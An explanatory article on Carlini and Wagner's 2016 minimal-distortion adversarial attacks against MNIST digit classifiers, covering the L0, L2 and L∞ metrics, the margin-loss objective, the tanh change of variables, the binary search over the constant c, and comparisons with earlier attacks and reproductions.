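# Carlini and Wagner's minimal-distortion attacks on MNIST classifiers and the imperceptibility of adversarial perturbations

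## Digit classifiers, adversarial examples and distances between images

An adversarial example is an input made by slightly changing one that a machine-learning system classifies correctly, so that the system gives the changed version a wrong label. For images, the change, or perturbation, adjusts the brightness of some or all of the pixels. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) published three attacks that search for the smallest perturbation that causes a wrong label. They wanted a way to test whether a proposed defence really protects a neural network. Many of their demonstrations used networks that read handwritten digits, and they reported that almost all the altered digits were visually indistinguishable from the originals. However, the attacks minimise a number computed from pixels, which is not a direct measure of what people can see.

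### MNIST and its classifiers

MNIST is a collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, each labelled from 0 to 9. Developers train a classifier on 60,000 of them and test it on the other 10,000. LeCun, Cortes and Burges explain in *The MNIST Database* that they drew the images from two sets gathered by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Census Bureau employees wrote one set and high-school students wrote the other. The institute had meant the employees' digits, which were much cleaner, for training and the students' digits for testing, so LeCun and colleagues mixed the two sets. They shrank each black-and-white original to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels, which softened its edges into grey, and centred the result in a frame of 28 by 28. Each of the 784 pixels holds a whole number from 0 to 255 (full ink). Researchers commonly divide these values by 255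 to get a scale from 0 to 1, which Carlini and Wagner use for all their distances.

The machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) reports that researchers widely consider MNIST too easy for current work and that people recognise essentially all of its digits. Critics have also complained that hundreds of publications reused the same 10,000 test images, so low error rates might partly reflect tuning to those images. Yadav and Bottou (2019) checked this in *Cold Case* by reconstructing 50,000 test digits that the makers of MNIST had never distributed. LeNet-5, a convolutional network designed in the 1990s, misclassified 0.82% of the official test images and 1.08% of the recovered ones. The usual error rates are therefore slightly too low, but the networks still recognise digits well. This makes MNIST useful for studying adversarial examples, because if such a network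 misclassifies a 7 that anyone can still read, the difficulty of the task does little to explain the error.

Besides MNIST, research on adversarial examples also uses CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which are harder to classify. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cats and trucks. ImageNet has more than 14 million labelled photographs, and classifiers usually sort them into 1,000 classes.

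A digit classifier is a function from 784 numbers to ten. The image x enters as a list of pixel values, and each layer of the network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function. (The commonest, ReLU, replaces negative values by zero.) The last of these layers produces ten raw scores, one for each digit, which researchers call logits. The softmax function then converts the logits z₀, …, z₉ into positive numbers that add up to 1:

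pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₀) + exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₉))

The softmax outputs are usually treated as probabilities, and the label is the digit with the largest one. Suppose an image of a seven produces a logit of 8.5 for "7", 3.5 for "9" and 0 for each of the other eight digits. Softmax gives "7" a probability of about 99.2% and "9" about 0.7%. Only the differences between logits matter, so adding the same amount to all ten would not change these probabilities. To make the network answer "9", an attacker has to close the gap of 5 between the logits for "7" and "9".

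### How an attacker uses the gradient

Let the original image be x and the perturbation δ, so that the altered image is x + δ. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong digit t and looks for a δ that makes the network classify x + δ as t. In an untargeted attack, any wrong digit counts as a success. The untargeted problem is easier, and an attacker can solve it by running a targeted attack on each of the nine wrong digits and keeping the result closest to x. In both cases, every pixel of x + δ must be between 0 and 1 so that it is still a valid image.

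Carlini and Wagner assume a white-box attacker, who has the network's architecture and all its weights. They justify this strong assumption by arguing that an attacker who can only submit images and observe the answers can train a substitute network on those answers and attack the substitute instead. Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an example made on one network also succeeds against another.

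With the weights in hand, the attacker can borrow the machinery of training. Training starts from a loss, a number that is large when the network's answers are wrong. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the gradient of the loss, meaning how fast it would rise or fall with a slight change to each weight. Gradient descent then nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. The attacker leaves the weights alone and computes the gradient with respect to the 784 pixels. If the loss measures how far the network is from answering t, each step is

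x ← x − η · ∇ₓ loss(x, t)

where η is a small step size and ∇ₓ denotes the gradient with respect to the pixels. The image drifts towards whatever the network labels t.

A small change to an input can greatly change a network's output. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with a toy network trained to compute the logical AND of two inputs. With the first input at 1, moving the second from 0.37 to 0.43 raised the output from 0.11 to 0.95. The gradient was small where the second input was close to 0, so an attacker would have had to search other regions of the input space.

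### Three ways to measure a change

"Slightly" needs a measure. The distortion of an adversarial example is the size of its perturbation under a stated distance, and three distances dominate the literature. For a perturbation with entries δ₁, …, δ₇₈₄ they are:

- L0 = the number of entries δᵢ that are not zero
- L2 = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ₇₈₄²)
- L∞ = the largest of |δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δ₇₈₄|

L0 is the number of pixels that changed, regardless of how much each one changed. L∞ is the largest change to any pixel, regardless of how many others changed as much. L2 is the ordinary Euclidean distance, which can stay small when many pixels each change a little. Carlini and Wagner built one attack for each distance, and they acknowledge that none of the three is a perfect measure of how similar two images look to a person.

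Two perturbations show how much the measures can differ. One changes a single pixel from 0 to 1. The other changes all 784 pixels by 1/28, brightening them where there is room and darkening those already at full value. Both have an L2 length of 1, the second because √(784 × (1/28)²) = 1.

| Perturbation | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel, from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All 784 pixels, by 1/28 each | 784 | 1 | about 0.036 |

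The L2 distance is at least the L∞ distance and at most the L∞ distance times the square root of the L0 distance. An L2 distance of 1 can therefore come from changing one pixel from black to white, changing every pixel slightly, or anything in between.

Changing every pixel slightly can affect a classifier far more than changing one pixel a lot. Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of 784 pixels, and every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. Changing one pixel by 1 changes the score by 0.1. Raising every pixel with a positive weight by 1/28 and lowering every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount raises the score by 784 × 0.1/28, or 2.8. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses this arithmetic to explain adversarial examples. It argues that neural networks behave linearly enough for many tiny changes, all pushing the output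 in the same direction, to add up to a large change.

### Attacks before 2016

Attacks on trained classifiers predate the interest in deep networks. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) traces them to 2004 work on spam filters, in which a few well-chosen changes to an email got it past a linear classifier. The same paper credits Battista Biggio's group with the first gradient-based attack of this kind. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013, put online in 2017), Biggio, Corona and colleagues used gradient descent to lower a classifier's score while keeping the altered input within a set distance of the original. Their main target was a detector of malicious PDF files, but they began with MNIST. They trained a linear classifier on 100 images to tell 3s from 7s, then altered a 3. The changes to all pixels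 could add up to at most 5,000 grey levels, or about 19.6 on the 0-to-1 scale. The classifier labelled the altered image a 7, though it only weakly resembled one.

This was a fixed-budget attack, in which the attacker sets a distance in advance and does as much damage as possible within it. Biggio and colleagues preferred this approach because an example that only just crosses the line between two classes is easy to defeat by moving the line a little, so a sensible attacker goes well past it.

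Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They looked for the image nearest to the original that the network would label t, which makes theirs a minimal-distortion attack and the direct predecessor of Carlini and Wagner's. Because finding the nearest such image exactly is hard, they minimised c times the size of the perturbation plus the network's loss for the label t, and searched for a suitable value of the constant c. They used L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that estimates curvature from successive gradients, in a version that keeps every pixel between 0 and 1.

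They measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel, which can be converted to an L2 distance by multiplying by 28, the square root of 784. For one small network with a test error of 1.64%, they found an altered version of every image they tried that the network misclassified. The average distortion was 0.058 per pixel, or an L2 distance of about 1.6. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel, nearly twice as large, caused that network no errors, so the direction of the change evidently mattered much more than its size.

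Three further attacks followed within two years:

- **The fast gradient sign method**, from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step, moving every pixel by the same amount ε up or down according to the sign of its gradient. With ε at 0.25 on MNIST it drove the error rate of one network to 89.4%. They defended so large an ε by observing that each MNIST pixel roughly encodes "ink" or "no ink", and that people read the altered digits without difficulty.
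- **JSMA**, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack of Papernot and colleagues, aims at a small L0 distance. It uses gradients to pick the two pixels that most favour the target digit, changes them, and repeats; it succeeded in 97.10% of attempts and altered 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of the 784.
- **DeepFool**, from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, is an untargeted attack that aims at a small L2 distance. It treats the network as linear around the current image, steps to the nearest class boundary of that linear approximation, and repeats until the label changes.

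Carlini and Wagner compared their attacks with these methods but left out the older work on spam and malware. In *Reflecting on "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks"*, Carlini (2022) counted this omission among the paper's faults, since it gave the impression that the field had begun in 2014 and people were by then using the paper as an introduction to the field. He admitted that he "honestly hadn't read any of" the earlier papers, but doubted that reading them would have changed the attacks much, because the problems were different enough to need new methods.

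### Upper and lower bounds

For any image and any network, there is some distance d to the nearest adversarial example. A successful attack finds one adversarial example, so the distortion of that example is an upper bound on d, but a closer one may exist.

A comparison by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues on a single MNIST network shows how loose an upper bound can be. They expressed the L2 length of each perturbation as a fraction of the length of the image. The average was 1.0 for the fast gradient sign method, 0.25 for Szegedy and colleagues' search and 0.20 for DeepFool. With the fast gradient sign method alone, the network would have seemed about five times as robust as it did with DeepFool.

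An attack that fails outright is even weaker evidence of how robust a classifier is. Biggio and colleagues found that neural networks resisted their plain gradient attack on PDF files much better than other classifiers. They attributed this to regions where the network's output was almost flat, which left gradient descent with no slope to follow. The attack worked much better when they added a term that drew the altered files towards known harmless ones.

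A lower bound requires a proof that no perturbation below a certain size changes the label. For a linear classifier with two classes, the proof is elementary geometry. If the sign of the score f(x) = w·x + b decides the class, the nearest boundary point is at an L2 distance of exactly |f(x)| / ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the L2 length of the weight vector. The upper and lower bounds are therefore equal.

Szegedy and colleagues sketched an early way to guarantee a deep network's robustness. Each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs by at most a factor computable from its weights. If L is the product of these factors, a perturbation of length ‖δ‖ shifts the vector of logits by at most L‖δ‖, and the difference between any two logits changes by at most √2 · L‖δ‖. So if the correct digit's logit exceeds every other by at least g, no perturbation shorter than g / (√2 · L) can change the label.

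The argument is sound, but it gives only a very weak guarantee. The factors that Szegedy and colleagues computed for the eight layers of AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, multiply to roughly 790,000, which would guarantee the label only against perturbations about a millionth the size of the lead. The product is how much a perturbation would grow if every layer stretched it by the maximum possible. No actual perturbation need be stretched that much, so the large product does not show that adversarial examples exist that close to the image.

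In 2016, proofs and attacks left a wide gap between the lower and upper bounds on a classifier's robustness. Carlini and Wagner observed that proofs were much harder to carry out in practice and that every attempt so far had relied on approximations. They chose to develop attacks strong enough to give a useful upper bound.

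## How the L2 attack searches for the smallest change

Carlini and Wagner expected a defence that stops the L2 attack to stop their other two attacks as well, and they urged designers of defences to show that their networks resist this attack. It follows the outline of Szegedy and colleagues' 2013 search, which minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the network's loss for the target label. Carlini and Wagner changed the loss, the optimiser and the method of keeping pixels valid, and they measured the effect of several of these choices.

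### From a constraint to a penalty

The attacker has an image x and a target digit t, and wants to

minimise ‖δ‖² such that the network labels x + δ as t, and every pixel of x + δ is between 0 and 1

where ‖δ‖ is the L2 distance. The smallest square belongs to the smallest distance, so squaring does not change the answer, and it gives the first term a very simple gradient, 2δ.

The condition on the label makes the problem hard because the label stays the same as the pixels change, until the image crosses a boundary and the label changes abruptly. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent has no direction to follow. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) point out in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* that a fixed-budget attack avoids this difficulty. Its constraints concern only the perturbation, so if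 a step makes δ too long, the attacker can shorten it. There is no equally simple way to move an image into the region that a network labels t. According to Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) in *Adversarial Frontiers*, the minimal-distortion problem still has no closed-form solution, and current attacks on it typically use gradient steps too.

Carlini and Wagner replaced the label with a function f that is positive while the network prefers some other digit and reaches zero when the target catches up. They then minimised

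‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

with the pixels still confined to the range from 0 to 1. The positive constant c sets how much the wrong label counts against the size of the change. For f they settled on the margin loss,

f(x′) = max( highest Z(x′)ᵢ with i ≠ t, minus Z(x′)ₜ ; −κ )

where Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit for digit i, and κ, the confidence parameter, is zero or more. Take again the seven with a logit of 8.5 for "7" and 3.5 for "9". If the target is "9" and κ is 0, f starts at 5 and falls to 0 as the two logits become equal. For an untargeted attack, f is instead the correct digit's logit minus the highest of the others, with the same floor.

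### An example with two pixels

A linear classifier of two-pixel images shows how the penalty works. Suppose the original class leads the target by

g(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2.6

logits, so that the label changes when g drops below zero. At x = (0.6, 0.7) the lead is 2. The weight vector (3, 4) has length 5, so the nearest boundary point is 2/5 = 0.4 away. To reach it, the attacker moves directly against the weights, to (0.36, 0.38).

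The penalty form should find the same point. For any c, the best perturbation points straight at the boundary, because the slope of g is the same everywhere. Only its length r is unknown. Moving a distance r lowers the lead by 5r, so up to the boundary the attack minimises

r² + c · (2 − 5r)

which is smallest at r = 2.5c. With c = 0.08 the search stops halfway, at a distance of 0.2, and the original class still leads by 1. With c = 0.16 it reaches the boundary at 0.4. A larger c gives the same result, since the penalty is zero beyond the boundary and going further would only increase r².

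For any linear classifier, the smallest sufficient c is 2d/‖w‖, where d is the distance to the boundary and ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. This value depends on the image as well as on the scale of the logits, so the attack has to search for c separately for each image. A second network with the same boundary but logits ten times as large would need a c of only 0.016, although its adversarial examples would be just as far from the original images.

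The confidence parameter κ sets how far the target class must lead. With κ = 1, g must fall from 2 to −1, which takes a distance of 3/5 = 0.6 and ends at (0.24, 0.22). Carlini and Wagner kept κ at 0 when they wanted the smallest change and raised it to make examples that transfer to other networks.

With κ = 0, the exact solution lies on the boundary, where the two logits are equal. Gradient descent tends to step back and forth across the boundary, because the penalty acts on one side and only the distance term acts on the other. Carlini's program *l2_attack.py* (2016) therefore checks the label after every step and saves the closest image so far that the network labels t.

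### Why the attack uses logits

Carlini and Wagner tried seven candidates for f. The first version of their paper compares the candidates in an untargeted attack on 1,000 instances. In the table, p and z are the correct digit's probability and logit, and p′ and z′ are the highest probability and logit among the other digits. The function softplus(u) = log(1 + eᵘ) is a smooth approximation to max(u, 0).

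| Objective | Formula | Average L2 distance | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁, cross-entropy | 1 + log p | 2.03 | 100% |
| f₂, lead in probability | max(p − p′, 0) | 1.34 | 78% |
| f₃, smoothed f₂ | softplus(p − p′) − log 2 | 1.33 | 53% |
| f₄, probability above one half | max(p − 0.5, 0) | 1.58 | 73% |
| f₅, log-probability of the other digits | −log(2 − 2p) | 1.11 | 100% |
| f₆, lead in logits | max(z − z′, 0) | 1.11 | 100% |
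| f₇, smoothed f₆ | softplus(z − z′) − log 2 | 1.13 | 100% |

The three objectives that use plain probabilities often failed. Their average distances presumably cover only the images on which they succeeded, which makes the objectives look better than they should. Cross-entropy, the usual choice in earlier work, never failed but had the largest average distance. The margin loss is f₆ with a target and the parameter κ added.

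The softmax function explains most of this. Suppose only two digits matter and the correct one leads by m logits, so its probability is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). As m changes, f₁ changes at a rate of 1/(1 + eᵐ). This rate is about 0.0000008 at a lead of 14 and 0.5 at the boundary, which is some 600,000 times larger. The rate for f₄ is p(1 − p), which is just as small at a lead of 14. The rate for f₆ is 1 all the way to the boundary.

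Since c multiplies this rate, no single value of c suits the whole search with cross-entropy. A value large enough to move the image away from its starting point is far too large near the boundary, where it leaves the distance term with little effect. Carlini and Wagner give this as the reason cross-entropy performs poorly. Rony and colleagues describe the same difficulty, noting that a trained network often gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, so the cross-entropy starts very low and rises by several orders of magnitude during the search.

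Cross-entropy has a second fault as an objective. The logarithm of p has no lower limit, so the attack can keep reducing f₁ by moving further from the original after the label has changed. Carlini and Wagner found that this produced "very strong, but very distant" adversarial examples. If an objective has a lower limit, moving further cannot reduce it once it reaches that limit.

Although f₅ uses a probability, it performs as well as f₆. With two digits, −log(2 − 2p) equals log(1 + eᵐ) − log 2, which is exactly f₇, because the logarithm undoes the exponential in the softmax. The important property is therefore a steady slope, and using logits is the most direct way to get one. Logits also avoid rounding errors when a probability is extremely close to 0 or 1. In the instructions for the published code, Carlini (2016) asks users to supply their network without its softmax layer.

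The final version of the paper repeated the comparison with targeted attacks on 1,000 MNIST instances. For f₆, it reports average L2 distances of 1.94 for the easiest wrong digit, 3.47 for a randomly chosen one and 6.03 for the hardest, and f₅ does almost as well. The paper's main results for the same kind of attack are only 1.36, 1.76 and 2.60. The larger figures are probably squared distances, because their square roots are 1.39, 1.86 and 2.46, and the variable called "l2dist" in Carlini's program holds the sum of the squared pixel changes, without a square root. Even so, the two experiments must have differed in their images or settings, because 2.46 is smaller than 2.60, and the square root of an average squared distance can't be smaller than the average of the same distances. If the figures are squared, the comparison also exaggerates the gaps between objectives, since one that produced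 distances 1.4 times as long would appear about twice as bad.

Two of the formulas in that version are also wrong, as Carlini acknowledged in 2022. He did not say which two, but they are probably f₁ and f₅, because rewriting them for a target digit introduced an error in each. As printed, f₁ is 1 minus the cross-entropy for the target, so minimising it would make the target less likely. The printed f₅ is −log(2pₜ − 2), where pₜ is the target's probability. Since pₜ cannot exceed 1, 2pₜ − 2 is never positive and the logarithm is undefined. The good results for f₅ suggest that the experiment used a different formula. Carlini called the errors trivial, said that rescaling by constants would fix them, and noted that the attack does not use either formula. He left the paper uncorrected because he regards it as a record of what he and Wagner wrote at the time.

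### Keeping every pixel between 0 and 1

Szegedy and colleagues' optimiser, L-BFGS, had a version that handles limits on each pixel directly. Most others do not, and Carlini and Wagner compared three ways of adding the limits:

- **Projected gradient descent** takes an ordinary step and then resets any pixel below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1. This can interfere with optimisers that carry information from one step to the next, because the image is no longer where the optimiser left it.
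- **Clipped gradient descent** lets the stored pixel values leave the range and clips them only when computing f. If a stored value has risen far above 1, a slight change to it makes no difference to f, and the search can get stuck.
- **A change of variables** replaces each pixel x′ᵢ with (tanh(wᵢ) + 1)/2 and searches over w. The tanh function always lies between −1 and 1, so any w produces a valid image.

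Carlini and Wagner chose the third method, the change of variables. In the comparison in the paper's first version, its average distance with f₆ was 1.11, against 1.16 for clipping and 1.27 for projection. With f₇, the averages were 1.13 for the change of variables, 1.18 for clipping and 1.14 for projection. With cross-entropy, the change of variables was the worst of the three. They therefore concluded that, among the best objectives, how the limits were enforced mattered much less than which objective was used.

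The change of variables has a drawback on MNIST, where much of each image is pure black. A pixel changes with w at a rate of 2x′(1 − x′), which is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel and zero for a black one. A fully black pixel would also require w to be minus infinity. Carlini's program avoids the infinite value by shrinking the range of the starting image very slightly, which puts black pixels at a w of about −7.6, where the rate is still only about 0.0000005.

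Carlini and Wagner used the Adam optimiser, which partly compensates for small gradients. Adam is a variant of gradient descent that scales each coordinate's steps using running averages of its gradient and squared gradient, so a coordinate with consistently tiny gradients can still move at a normal pace. At the program's default learning rate of 0.01, a step changes w by roughly 0.01 when the gradient keeps the same sign, so turning a black pixel mid-grey takes about 760 steps.

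Plain gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum, and Adam found equally good adversarial examples in Carlini and Wagner's tests, but Adam converged nearly ten times faster. It came within 5% of the optimum in 1,000 steps in 92% of cases, but Carlini and Wagner ran it for 10,000 steps.

### The complete procedure

The only remaining choice is c. If it is too small, the label does not change. If it is too large, the search may reduce f by whatever route is quickest and end up farther away than necessary. Carlini and Wagner found that the smallest c that changes the label is often the best, and they looked for it by binary search. With the settings in Carlini's program, the attack on one image and one target runs as follows:

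1. Set c to 0.001.
2. Set w so that x′ is the original image x, and clear Adam's running averages.
3. Compute the gradient of ‖x′ − x‖² + c · f(x′) with respect to w, and let Adam update w.
4. If the network labels x′ as t with a lead of at least κ, and x′ is closer to x than any earlier success, save it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 up to 10,000 times.
6. If any image in this run succeeded, record c as an upper limit. Otherwise record it as a lower limit.
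7. Multiply c by ten if no run has succeeded yet. Otherwise set it halfway between the two limits. Return to step 2.
8. After a fixed number of runs, take the closest saved image, round its pixels to whole grey levels and check the label again.

Carlini and Wagner's experiments used 20 values of c, while the program tries nine by default. With 20 values and 10,000 steps for each, the attack computes 200,000 gradients for a single image and target. If the user asks for ten or more runs, the last one repeats the smallest c that has worked.

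On the two-pixel classifier, the nine runs would first try c = 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, which fail, and then 1, which succeeds. Halving the interval then gives 0.55, 0.325 and 0.2125, which succeed, 0.156, which fails, and 0.184, which succeeds. The threshold of 0.16 lies between the last two values. Every successful run ends at the same distance of 0.4, so for a linear classifier the binary search finds no smaller change after the first c that works.

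On real networks, the value of c affects the distance. For f₂, Carlini and Wagner tried values from 0.01 to 1,000,000 in their first version. The attack rarely succeeded with c below 1, gave stable results from 1 to 100 and became less effective above 100. The smallest successful c gave a distance within 5% of the best c's distance in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98% of cases. Choosing the smallest successful c is therefore a good rule of thumb, but it does not guarantee the smallest distance.

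The best value of c also varies widely between images. When Rony and colleagues ran the attack on MNIST with nine search steps, it ranged from 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) to 2⁵ (32). Networks trained on adversarial examples often needed higher values. This is consistent with the linear formula 2d/‖w‖, in which the required c is larger when the boundary is farther away or the slope is gentler.

An attack with too few search steps may therefore never reach a large enough c. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) applies the attack to tasks built from MNIST digits and varies its strength by setting the number of search steps to 3, 5, 7, 9 or 11. If c starts at Carlini's default of 0.001, three steps would never raise it above 0.1. If such a short search fails, the attacker learns little about how far the nearest adversarial example is from the original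 image.

### Curved boundaries and dead ends

In the two-pixel example, the slope of g always points to the nearest part of the boundary. A deep network's boundary bends, and a small addition to the example shows how that can mislead the search. Let the original class's lead be the smaller of two functions, g(x) from before and

h(x) = 2x₁ − 0.2

At (0.6, 0.7), g is 2 and h is 1, so the lead is 1. The nearest boundary point is still (0.36, 0.38), at a distance of 0.4. But near the starting point only h affects the lead, and h depends only on the first pixel. Gradient descent therefore darkens that pixel until the image reaches the boundary at (0.1, 0.7), which is 0.5 from the start. No small move from there reduces the total, so the search stops at this local minimum. Changing c would not help, because a smaller value leaves the image short of the boundary and a larger one leads to the same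 point.

A different starting point can help. If the search begins at (0.6, 0.3), g is 0.4 and h is 1, so g now determines the lead, and with a suitable c the search reaches the closer solution. Carlini and Wagner proposed restarting the L2 attack from random points. They drew these points from a ball around the original image, with a radius equal to the distance of the best adversarial example so far, and ran gradient descent from each. In the first version of their paper, they reported that this reduced the distortion by 12% on average. Carlini's program instead begins every run at the original image, so with its default settings the attack is somewhat weaker than the one the paper describes.

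A large c makes the search more likely to get stuck in a local minimum. At the original image, δ and the gradient of the squared distance are both zero, so the first step follows the penalty alone. With a moderate c, the distance term soon becomes large enough to influence the direction. With a very large c, the search moves toward whichever part of the boundary lowers f fastest, and the distance term takes over only after the label has changed. The image then moves along the boundary to the point nearest the original if the boundary is flat, but it may stop at a local minimum if the boundary is curved.

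Even with restarts and a careful choice of c, the attack gives only an upper bound on the smallest change. Scionis and colleagues note that different methods, or even different settings of the same method, may return different distances for the same image. They therefore combine several attacks and keep the smallest distance found for each image.

### Rounding to grey levels

The attack treats pixels as continuous, but an ordinary greyscale image file can store only 256 levels. Carlini and Wagner therefore rounded each pixel of the finished image to the nearest level. This moves a pixel by at most half a level, or about 0.002. Even if all 784 pixels of an MNIST image moved that far, the image would shift by an L2 distance of only about 0.055.

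Even such a small shift can undo the attack, because with κ = 0 the image lies almost exactly on the boundary. In the two-pixel example, the solution (0.36, 0.38) corresponds to grey levels of 91.8 and 96.9, which round to 92 and 97. At these values g is about 0.004, so the classifier again chooses the original class. Lowering the first pixel by one level, to 91, makes g negative again and increases the distance only from 0.400 to 0.402.

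Carlini and Wagner suggested the same kind of repair for real images. If rounding spoils an adversarial example, the attacker can change one pixel at a time by whole grey levels until the network gives the wrong label again. They counted an attack as successful only if the rounded image still fooled the network. Earlier researchers had mostly ignored rounding, which did little harm because changes as large as 0.1 per pixel usually survive it.

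### Carlini's later view of the design

In his 2022 retrospective, Carlini called the attack "too complicated". To get the best performance he could, he used Adam, 10,000 steps per run, 20 rounds of binary search and the tanh substitution. He recalled that each improved the results by about 5%. But the attack was very slow, and its many parts made it hard to understand.

Carlini still thought the central idea was correct: test networks with gradient descent instead of specially devised heuristics. Researchers had studied gradient descent thoroughly because they used it to train networks. He argued that a clever method that works on an ordinary network is much harder to adapt to a defended one. His list of refinements does not include the margin loss, but the comparison of objectives suggests that choosing this loss made more than a 5% difference.

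Later attacks support his view that much of the computation was unnecessary. Rony and colleagues' attack does not use c. At each step, it turns the perturbation in the direction that the gradient indicates, without changing its length. Before the next step, it shortens the perturbation slightly if the image is already adversarial and lengthens it otherwise. It also rescales every gradient to the same length, so it can use cross-entropy without being affected by that loss's changing slope. Rony and colleagues obtained distances comparable to Carlini and Wagner's with about a hundredth of the iterations. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, their untargeted attack took less than ten minutes, while the older one took more than 35 hours.

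Carlini preferred an even simpler method, which its inventors also named projected gradient descent (PGD). After each ordinary gradient step, PGD brings the image back within a preset distance of the original and within the valid pixel range. Carlini wrote that he and Wagner could and should have done the same. PGD doesn't need c because its distance budget is fixed, but an attacker has to rerun it with different budgets to estimate the smallest distance.

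## What the attacks found on an undefended digit classifier

Carlini and Wagner first measured their attacks on networks with no defence against adversarial examples. Their MNIST classifier was a convolutional network, one whose early layers slide small filters across the image. It had four layers of 3-by-3 filters, two steps that each halved the image's width and height, and two layers of 200 units each before the ten logits. They copied the design and training settings from the paper that proposed defensive distillation, the defence they wanted to test. The network labelled 99.5% of the test digits correctly.

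Carlini and Wagner attacked the first 1,000 test images and reported three averages for each distance metric. The best case uses whichever of the nine wrong digits needed the smallest change, so it amounts to an untargeted attack. The worst case uses the digit that needed the largest change, and the average case uses a wrong digit picked at random. If the network already misclassifies an image, the best-case distance is zero. This hardly affects the MNIST results, but the CIFAR-10 network was only 80% accurate, so zeros probably make up about a fifth of its best-case distances.

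### The L0 and L∞ attacks

The L0 distance counts changed pixels, so gradient descent cannot minimize it directly. The L0 attack instead uses the L2 attack to rule out pixels one at a time. It first runs the L2 attack with all 784 pixels free to change. It then multiplies each pixel's change by the gradient of the margin loss at the altered image to estimate how much that pixel helped produce the wrong label. It restores the least helpful pixel to its original value, fixes it there, and reruns the L2 attack on the rest. It repeats these steps until the L2 attack fails, then returns the last successful image.

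The two-pixel classifier from the previous section shows the effect. The original class leads by 2 logits, and the L2 attack darkens the pixels by 0.24 and 0.32. With weights of 3 and 4, these changes lower the lead by 0.72 and 1.28. The first pixel contributes less, so the L0 attack restores it, and the second must then darken by 0.5 to remove the whole lead. The number of changed pixels drops from two to one, while the L2 distance rises from 0.4 to 0.5.

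Carlini and Wagner also tried eliminating the pixel that had changed least, but this left 1.5 times as many changed pixels. Even with the better rule, the attack stops at a set of pixels it cannot shrink further, though a smaller set may exist. JSMA, the earlier L0 attack by Papernot and colleagues, adds pixels to its set instead of removing them and turns each one fully white.

The L∞ distance causes a different problem, because it depends only on the largest change. Gradient descent reduces that change while another, almost as large, is free to grow. The two pixels then swap places and the search makes little progress. Carlini and Wagner instead set a ceiling τ and penalised every change that exceeded it, minimising

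c · f(x + δ) + Σᵢ max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0)

The ceiling τ starts at 1. Each time the attack succeeds with all changes below τ, it lowers τ by 10% and continues from the current solution. In the two-pixel example, the best solution darkens both pixels by 2/7, about 0.286. The search succeeds with a ceiling of 0.314 and fails at the next one, 0.282, so the result lies between 0.286 and 0.314. In both the L0 and L∞ attacks, c starts very low and doubles until the search succeeds.

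### Distances on MNIST

All three attacks succeeded on every image, whichever target they used. The table gives their mean distances beside those of earlier methods, which Carlini and Wagner ran on the same network. If a method succeeded less than 100% of the time, its success rate appears in brackets and its mean covers only the successes.

| Distance | Attack | Best case | Average case | Worst case |
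|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Carlini and Wagner | 8.5 | 16 | 33 |
| L0 | JSMA guided by probabilities | 17 | 45 | 100 |
| L0 | JSMA guided by logits | 20 | 56 | 180 (98%) |
| L2 | Carlini and Wagner | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| L2 | DeepFool | 2.11 | – | – |
| L∞ | Carlini and Wagner | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| L∞ | Iterative gradient sign | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| L∞ | Fast gradient sign | 0.22 | 0.26 (42%) | – (0%) |

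DeepFool is untargeted, so it has only a best-case figure, with perturbations 55% longer than those of the L2 attack. The L0 attack changed an average of 16 pixels, or 2% of the image, about a third as many as JSMA. Papernot and colleagues reported a lower average for JSMA, 32 pixels, but they used a different network and limited changes to 14.5% of the pixels. Carlini and Wagner set no limit and counted every successful attack, however many pixels it changed.

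The improvement was smallest for L∞. The iterative gradient sign method, which takes many small steps where the fast version takes one, came close to the new attack on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, its best-case average distortion was lower than the new attack's, at 0.0078 against 0.0092. This contradicts Carlini and Wagner's statement that their attacks found closer adversarial examples for every distance metric on all three datasets.

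Other researchers have largely reproduced the L2 results. Rony and colleagues trained a network of the same design and attacked the same 1,000 images, obtaining 1.40 for the untargeted attack, 1.95 averaged over all nine wrong digits and 2.54 for the hardest digit. In *EAD*, a paper on a related attack, Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017) used Carlini and Wagner's own model and 1,000 randomly selected images, and obtained 1.38, 1.97 and 2.64. The best and worst cases agree well with the original paper, but both average-case figures are more than 10% above the original paper's 1.76. Carlini and Wagner (2017) reported a mean of 2.05 for an unprotected MNIST network in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, so 1.76 may be a little low for a typical target.

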